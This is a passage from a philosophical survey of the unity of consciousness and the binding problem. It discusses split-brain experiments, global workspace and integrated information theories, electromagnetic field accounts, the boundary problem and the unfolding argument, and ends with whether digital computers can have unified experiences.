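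In a later paper, *Hard Problems of Unified Experience from the Perspective of Neuroscience*, LaRock grants that neuronal binding might be necessary, for instance to reduce errors. But he turns to a view he calls emergent subject dualism, in which a subject that emerges from the brain unifies experience. He would therefore accept an explanation only if it accounted for the subject who has the experiences. Such a subject would answer James's question about who thinks the whole sentence, but LaRock would still have to explain how a brain produces a subject and why that subject has the experiences together.

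### Whether anything is left over

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does in a person's thinking and behaviour. For them, a pain and the sight of a book belong together if the person can report both, reason about both and let both guide an action. Explaining how the brain makes information jointly available would therefore fully explain unity. An account of feature binding would supply part of that explanation, since a person who can report *red* and *square* can also report *red square*. Theories of attention and working memory would have to supply the rest.

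Introspection gives this view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Christopher Hill, despite trying hard, cannot find an experience that contains all his others. Hill thinks that "unity" covers several relations, including joint access, competition for attention and the binding of features, which resemble one another but have no common nature. If he is right, explaining feature binding would fully explain one kind of unity, and researchers would have to explain each of the others separately.

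Bayne and Chalmers object that functional relations can fail, as access apparently did in Sperling's experiment, whereas the unity thesis says that phenomenal unity can't. They make the same objection to the theory that a state is conscious when the person has a thought about it, because someone could think "I am in pain" and "I see a book" without ever thinking "I am in pain and see a book". If the unity thesis is true, these theories are false.

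A functionalist can reject the thesis and say that experience is normally unified but needn't be. Bayne and Chalmers accept this as a reasonable reply, though it means giving up a strong intuition. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) argues instead that the thesis is trivially true on every plausible definition of a subject, and so conflicts with no major theory of consciousness. For example, if a subject is by definition whatever has one unified set of experiences, two separate sets would belong to two subjects. Bayne and Chalmers considered a definition like this and replied that it doesn't explain why experiences come in unified sets.

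They tentatively suggest that the total experience may be basic, with the pain and the sight of the book as aspects of it, though they call the idea highly speculative. On this view, it is a mistake to begin by looking for something that joins separate experiences, and they would accept an account of how a total experience arises and acquires its structure. Feature binding would then explain why the total experience includes a red square and not a blue one, but it would not be needed to unify that experience.

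In *How we get there from here*, Valerie Hardcastle tries to dissolve the problem using neuroscience. She traces it to the assumption that the brain handles perception in small, separate steps whose results must later be tied together. She conjectures that perceptions correspond to patterns in the activity of the whole system. She describes this activity using a phase space, in which each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate, so the state of a million neurons is a single point. The point tends to move towards stable states, or attractors. A bifurcation is a change in the arrangement of those states, such as one splitting into two. If a perception is a pattern of bifurcations, there are no separate pieces to join. Hardcastle would accept a match between these patterns and the structure of perception as an explanation.

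But the brains of two people can also be described as one point in a larger space, and so can James's twelve men. Hardcastle must therefore also rely on the fact that the neurons of one brain affect one another. Two separate networks with three stable states each have nine joint stable states, but connections between them might leave only three. This is a real difference between one system and two, though it comes in degrees. Her proposal also leaves feature binding unexplained, because the brain must still settle into different states for a red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle.

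### Whether experience is as unified as it seems

Bayne and Chalmers count the philosopher Daniel Dennett among those who think that consciousness is often or usually disunified and that much of its apparent unity is an illusion. Someone who takes this view has to explain why people believe their experience is unified. An account of memory, judgement and speech could do that, and the deeper question about phenomenal unity would no longer need an answer.

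In *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a reason to doubt that everyday experience is unified. He imagines driving absent-mindedly along a familiar road while thinking about philosophy. He sees the road, feels the wheel and has thoughts, but the thoughts hardly affect the driving. When he asks himself whether these experiences are unified, they seem to be. But asking may create the unity, just as opening a refrigerator to check its light turns the light on.

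Memory doesn't settle whether experience is unified. Someone who remembers three experiences together may not have had them together, just as three balls now in one hand may have been apart a moment ago. Schwitzgebel tried catching himself off guard over several days and found the answer difficult to judge. The error could also run the other way, since, as one reader replied, introspection might break up an experience that was whole.

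Schwitzgebel would accept an explanation of how an act of introspection brings separate experiences together, perhaps by representing the person as having all of them. When a person isn't introspecting, he suspects that their experience is only partly unified. The senses sometimes cooperate closely, and feature binding is presumably an example of this. A driver's thoughts about philosophy are more loosely linked to the sight of the road, although a sudden danger ahead will interrupt them. If Schwitzgebel is right, researchers would have to explain how strongly different brain processes affect one another from moment to moment, which depends partly on the connections between them.

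## Does the unity of experience depend on how neurons are connected?

One way to test whether the unity of experience depends on neural connections is to study split-brain patients. To stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading, surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the thick band of axons that joins the brain's two hemispheres. If experiences belong together because the neurons behind them are connected, the operation should have made the patients' experience less unified, and might even have split it into two separate streams.

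### The classic tests

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga tested such patients one hemisphere at a time. Signals from the left half of the visual field go to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. Signals from the right half go to the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. The corpus callosum normally lets the hemispheres share this information.

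When an object appeared briefly on the left, split-brain patients typically said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick it out with their left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and could not explain the drawing. In another test, Joe had to name a digit shown on his left. He guessed aloud, then pointed up or down with his left hand to correct the guess until he reached the right number. De Haan and colleagues point out that although this looks like two people playing a game, one person who knew the digit and struggled to say it might behave the same way.

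Other results fit less well with the idea of two isolated minds. Most patients can't say whether two shapes on opposite sides of the visual field are the same, but they can usually tell whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended. They also see motion when a dot flashes on one side and then on the other. They behave normally in everyday life and report feeling no different after the operation. Structures beneath the cortex still connect the hemispheres, so the surgery leaves some routes for information to pass between them.

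### One perceiver or two

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. If each hemisphere had its own perceiver, patients should respond well with the left hand only to things on the left, and with the right hand or in words only to things on the right. Instead, they could report whether something was present anywhere in view, and recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whichever way they responded. This held even when they were very confident in their answers, and the researchers took high confidence as a sign of conscious perception. The patients still couldn't compare things across the two sides. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one perceiver. De Haan and colleagues compare this perceiver's situation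 to watching a film with the sound out of step.

*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) gives three other explanations. Structures below the cortex may pass on rough information about where something is. Either hemisphere can control simple pointing with either hand. And after years of practice, the hemispheres may exchange signals through tiny movements of the eyes or face, a process called cross-cueing. A patient known as LB could name any digit from 2 to 9 shown on his left, but he took steadily longer for larger ones. He said he counted silently until one number stood out.

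Reaction times could therefore help detect cross-cueing. Pinto's patients pointed to a location as quickly when the hand and the target were on opposite sides as when they were on the same side. That counts against a slow exchange of cues, but not against one hemisphere controlling both hands. Only the left hemisphere could have produced the spoken answers, and Volz and colleagues complain that nobody reported how long those answers took. According to Volz and colleagues, information about location crossed between the hemispheres but information about identity did not, whereas Pinto and colleagues report above-chance identification by every kind of response.

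Volz and colleagues think the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. They cite an experiment in which split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when it was divided between the two sides, while healthy people were no faster. But many unconscious processes run side by side in a healthy brain, so two simultaneous searches don't necessarily require two streams of consciousness. Work with another patient, DDC, seems to count against this view. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that he was very poor at matching things across the midline, though confident in his answers, and could combine the two sides when the task forced him to go step by step. Either a single mind working deliberately or two minds that had learned to cooperate could explain this.

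In a review by de Haan and colleagues, researchers from both camps agreed that the evidence could not settle how many perceivers a split-brain patient has. They suggested asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to indicate the choice only by imagining an activity assigned to it, which a scan might detect separately in each hemisphere. Two perceivers choosing independently would agree about one time in four, and ten times in a row only about once in a million. Frequent disagreement would be strong evidence for two perceivers, but constant agreement would be harder to interpret because two perceivers with the same past might have the same preferences.

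### A centimetre of fibres

A surgeon operating on a patient known as BT meant to cut his whole corpus callosum but stopped when an artery became congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared BT with three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. The table gives correct answers out of the number of trials.

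| Test | BT (some fibres left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | no result |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | no result |
| Locate a touch using the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Show the matching place on the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
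| Name an object held in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

The researchers had expected BT to share only visual information between his hemispheres, because the fibres at the back mainly join visual areas, but he showed no deficit on any test. TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, although she could use that hand to show exactly where someone had touched it.

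Bekir and colleagues see the three complete cases as fitting the classic picture, with no sign of the free choice of response that Pinto and colleagues found. The samples are small, and time since surgery may explain part of the disagreement. These three patients were tested 6 to 34 months after surgery. Jarrett (2017) notes in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks* that Pinto's patients had had their surgery many years earlier, long enough for other ways of sharing information between the hemispheres to develop.

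Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, used brain scans to compare how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together. The pattern was close to normal in patients with some fibres left, and broke down after a complete cut. The researchers suspect that BT's brain rerouted signals through his remaining fibres. Earlier patients with a similar remnant had some deficits when tested within six months of surgery, which fits this idea. But BT was first tested almost six years after surgery, so he may never have had any deficits. Rerouting could equally have involved strengthening old synapses or forming new ones.

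Michael Miller, who led the work with BT, told Fernandez that the work could be direct evidence that unified consciousness needs only a connection at the back of the brain. The tests measured whether BT could use information from both sides together, which is called access unity. They can't show that a patient who fails them has two experiences.

### Broadcasting

Theories of consciousness differ over what the cut connections did. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it from specialised areas to a network, mainly in the frontal cortex, that makes it widely available for speech, memory and action. On this theory, experiences are unified because they are part of the same broadcast. Each hemisphere has its own frontal cortex, so a complete cut should leave two workspaces and two subjects, though de Haan and colleagues note that the theory is not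 very explicit about this.

Oxford University Press's *Conscious unity, split perception* (2017) presents Pinto and colleagues' results as a serious challenge to the theory. The theory's defenders can reply that cross-cueing would let two workspaces behave like one, and that Bekir and colleagues found the classic deficits again.

When healthy people track several moving objects, each hemisphere independently follows the ones in the opposite half of the visual field, yet people seem to experience them all. On Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, one mind can therefore have experiences whose information the brain never combines, and a split brain may simply be an extreme case of this. A workspace theorist could answer that the tracking results still reach a common workspace through the corpus callosum.

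### Causal structure

According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, causal connections join separate features into one experience. The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much of a system's power to affect itself would be lost if the system were divided into parts. Under the theory, when groups of neurons overlap, only the group with the highest Φ is conscious.

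Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hemisphere alone has a Φ of 10 and the whole brain has a Φ of 15. The whole brain is then the only subject. If cutting the corpus callosum lowers the whole brain's Φ to 3, each hemisphere becomes a subject. Similarly, in a simple model in Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness*, cutting the links between the two halves split one highly integrated group into two. A much less integrated group still included both halves, because they shared input from below the cortex.

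Since Φ depends on what units could do to one another, connections count even between silent neurons. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large flat grid of simple logic gates therefore has a high Φ even when every gate is off, and that a big enough grid would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Gómez-Emilsson recounts in *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind* that Tononi accepted this conclusion and replied that the grid would have an experience like that of looking at a blank wall. The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who have other reasons to believe the theory.

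In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) argue that the visual field feels extended because neurons in early visual cortex connect with their neighbours to form a grid. Groups of neurons in the grid overlap and contain one another, as do the corresponding regions of experienced space. If this is right, changing the connections should change the experience even when neural activity and behaviour stay comparable.

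Song, Haun and Tononi (2017) looked for such a change in *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*. They repeatedly flashed two points at the same time in different parts of the visual field, which should strengthen the connections between the neurons that respond to each place. Stronger connections should make the two places feel more closely related, and so nearer. After training, people perceived the distance between them as shorter, and the effect extended beyond the space between the two places.

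The theory predicts this result, but nobody measured the connections. Training could also have changed how the neurons respond, and under almost any theory that could change perceived distance. A decisive test would have to change the connections while keeping activity the same. The training was also meant to strengthen existing synapses, so it provides little evidence about the effects of new ones.

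Two planned experiments use natural differences in wiring. Less visual cortex corresponds to the blind spot, the patch of the retina without receptors, and *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* uses Tononi's theory to predict that there may seem to be less space there. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* concerns people with damage to early visual cortex. According to the theory, part of their visual space should be missing altogether, and distances across the gap should seem distorted.

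### Electromagnetic fields

Active neurons produce an electromagnetic field that spreads through the surrounding tissue. Hunt (2026), in *The goo that binds us*, argues that consciousness arises from this field and is unified because the field is continuous, unlike separate spikes. Hunt also stresses the field's speed. At about 50 kilometres a second, a change in the field would cross 15 centimetres of brain in 3 microseconds, whereas a spike travelling at 10 to 100 metres a second would take 1.5 to 15 milliseconds. Jones (2016), in *Neuroelectrical Approaches To Binding Problems*, argues that synchronous firing would matter only indirectly, because it produces a stronger field.

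Critics object that the field may be a by-product with no effect on neurons. Hunt replies that fields as weak as 0.74 millivolts per millimetre can alter the timing of spikes, and that the brain produces fields of this strength. This is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't show that fields carry experience.

Split-brain patients are also difficult for field theories to explain. A field can spread across a surgical cut, yet most of these patients can't compare shapes shown on opposite sides of their vision. A field theorist could say that the corpus callosum keeps the fields of the two hemispheres coordinated, but then the connections would largely determine what the field joins.

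### Where one mind ends

If neurons join to form one mind, the boundary problem is to explain why the joining stops at the edge of a brain, or of some part of it. In *Binding Problem*, the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a group that studies consciousness, argues that communication can't be the whole explanation. People in a country communicate too, but the country doesn't seem to have an experience of its own. Neurons within one brain area communicate more closely with each other than with the rest of the brain, but the area doesn't seem to have a separate mind. Lamme's view makes the problem harder, because if two streams of information can belong to one subject without being combined, it is unclear why the streams in two people's heads don't also belong to one subject.

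QRI also objects that communication comes in degrees, whereas two experiences seem to occur either together or apart. Integrated information theory does provide a sharp boundary, but it implies that a tiny physical change could replace two subjects with one. Suppose that two hemispheres each have a Φ of 10 and the connections between them grow stronger one at a time. If one last synapse raised the Φ of the whole from 9.99 to 10.01, a single subject would replace the two. A defender can accept this jump, and anyone who thinks experience can be partly unified doesn't need a sharp boundary.

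Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, allow that the theory may explain which neurons form one subject at a single moment, but they raise a problem about how that subject continues over time. Suppose one group of neurons, A, has the highest Φ in a brain, and a separate group, B, then overtakes it. If the person's self stays with A, the person is no longer the largest consciousness in their own brain. If the self moves to B, it jumps there without crossing the space between.

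A theorist could avoid this problem by denying that a self lasts from one moment to the next. Each moment would then have its own subject, and memory could explain why these subjects seem to be one person. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson also mention adopting a different account of what exists, or denying that experience needs binding at all. Either of these last two options would give up much of the theory's appeal as an account of unity.

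QRI's own solution is a closed pocket in the brain's electromagnetic field. QRI argues that where field lines form closed loops, energy can circulate inside the pocket without leaving it, which would give a mind a definite edge. One objection, which Gómez-Emilsson himself raises about ordinary fields, is that a field acts only from each point to its neighbours, so it is not a single thing. He replies that the overall shape of a field may have effects that its local values do not. In the Aharonov–Bohm effect, for instance, a magnetic field enclosed in a coil affects electrons that pass around the coil, where the magnetic field is zero. The effect is real, but he leaves open whether anything in the brain depends on shape in this way.

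### Plasticity and the unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues presented the unfolding argument, which holds that no behavioural experiment could confirm a theory that ties consciousness to causal structure. In a network with feedback, units affect their own later activity. Over a limited time, a network without feedback can produce the same behaviour if it has a separate layer for each step. For example, a feedback network of 10 units that runs for 100 steps becomes 100 layers of 10 units each. Both networks give the same answers, including answers to questions about experience, but according to integrated information theory, the first may be conscious and the second can't be. The same worry applies to Grasso and colleagues' prediction. If behaviour includes what people report, asking them couldn't reveal a change in experience that left their behaviour the same.

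Plasticity matters because the unfolded copy has fixed connections. If the original's synapses change as it runs, its response to an input depends on what it has already encountered, and a copy built from its starting connections will soon respond differently. A defender of the argument could unfold the synapses too, by treating each synapse's strength as another quantity passed from layer to layer. Ten units with 100 connections would then need 110 quantities in each layer. With this change, the argument holds in principle for a limited period, but nobody could build such a copy of a brain, which has trillions of changing synapses.

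Even if plasticity defeats the argument, that wouldn't show that consciousness requires plasticity, only that experiments might be able to test whether it does. The synapses would also have to change during the behaviour in question. Their strength could change quickly enough, but new synapses would usually form too late.

### Counting subjects

The number of subjects in a system affects how much its treatment matters. If a split-brain patient has two streams of experience, one injury might cause two pains. De Haan and colleagues mention philosophers who think such a patient might have somewhere between one and two perspectives, or two perspectives that share some experiences. Ordinary ways of counting whose suffering matters don't cover these cases.

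Gómez-Emilsson draws a more disputed conclusion. He argues that a system can't have a bound experience if its basic units and the rules for updating them are fixed in advance. Each unit then responds only to its neighbours, and any larger whole is a pattern that an observer picks out. If so, conventional digital computers can't have bound experiences, even if they simulate a brain exactly. He also speculates that suffering is the difficulty a bound whole has in settling into a single state. On this view, a computer could describe terrible pain without feeling any. If he is wrong, people who relied on his argument could ignore real suffering.

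One reader objected that a digital computer can reproduce, step by step, the behaviour of the systems that Gómez-Emilsson thinks can be conscious. Gómez-Emilsson replied that the computer would need many small steps and much bookkeeping to imitate what the original does as one event, and that the imitated whole would have a boundary only for someone who knew how to interpret the steps. The need for extra steps and bookkeeping doesn't show that the computer lacks experience. The argument about boundaries assumes that a unified experience requires a unified physical thing, which a functionalist would deny.

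Gómez-Emilsson's argument is also a problem for the usual picture of the brain, in which neurons are units that affect one another only through local signals. Such neurons seem no better able to form a whole than the parts of a computer. He accepts that something else in the brain must do the binding, and speculates that one possible site is the hollow interior of microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons.
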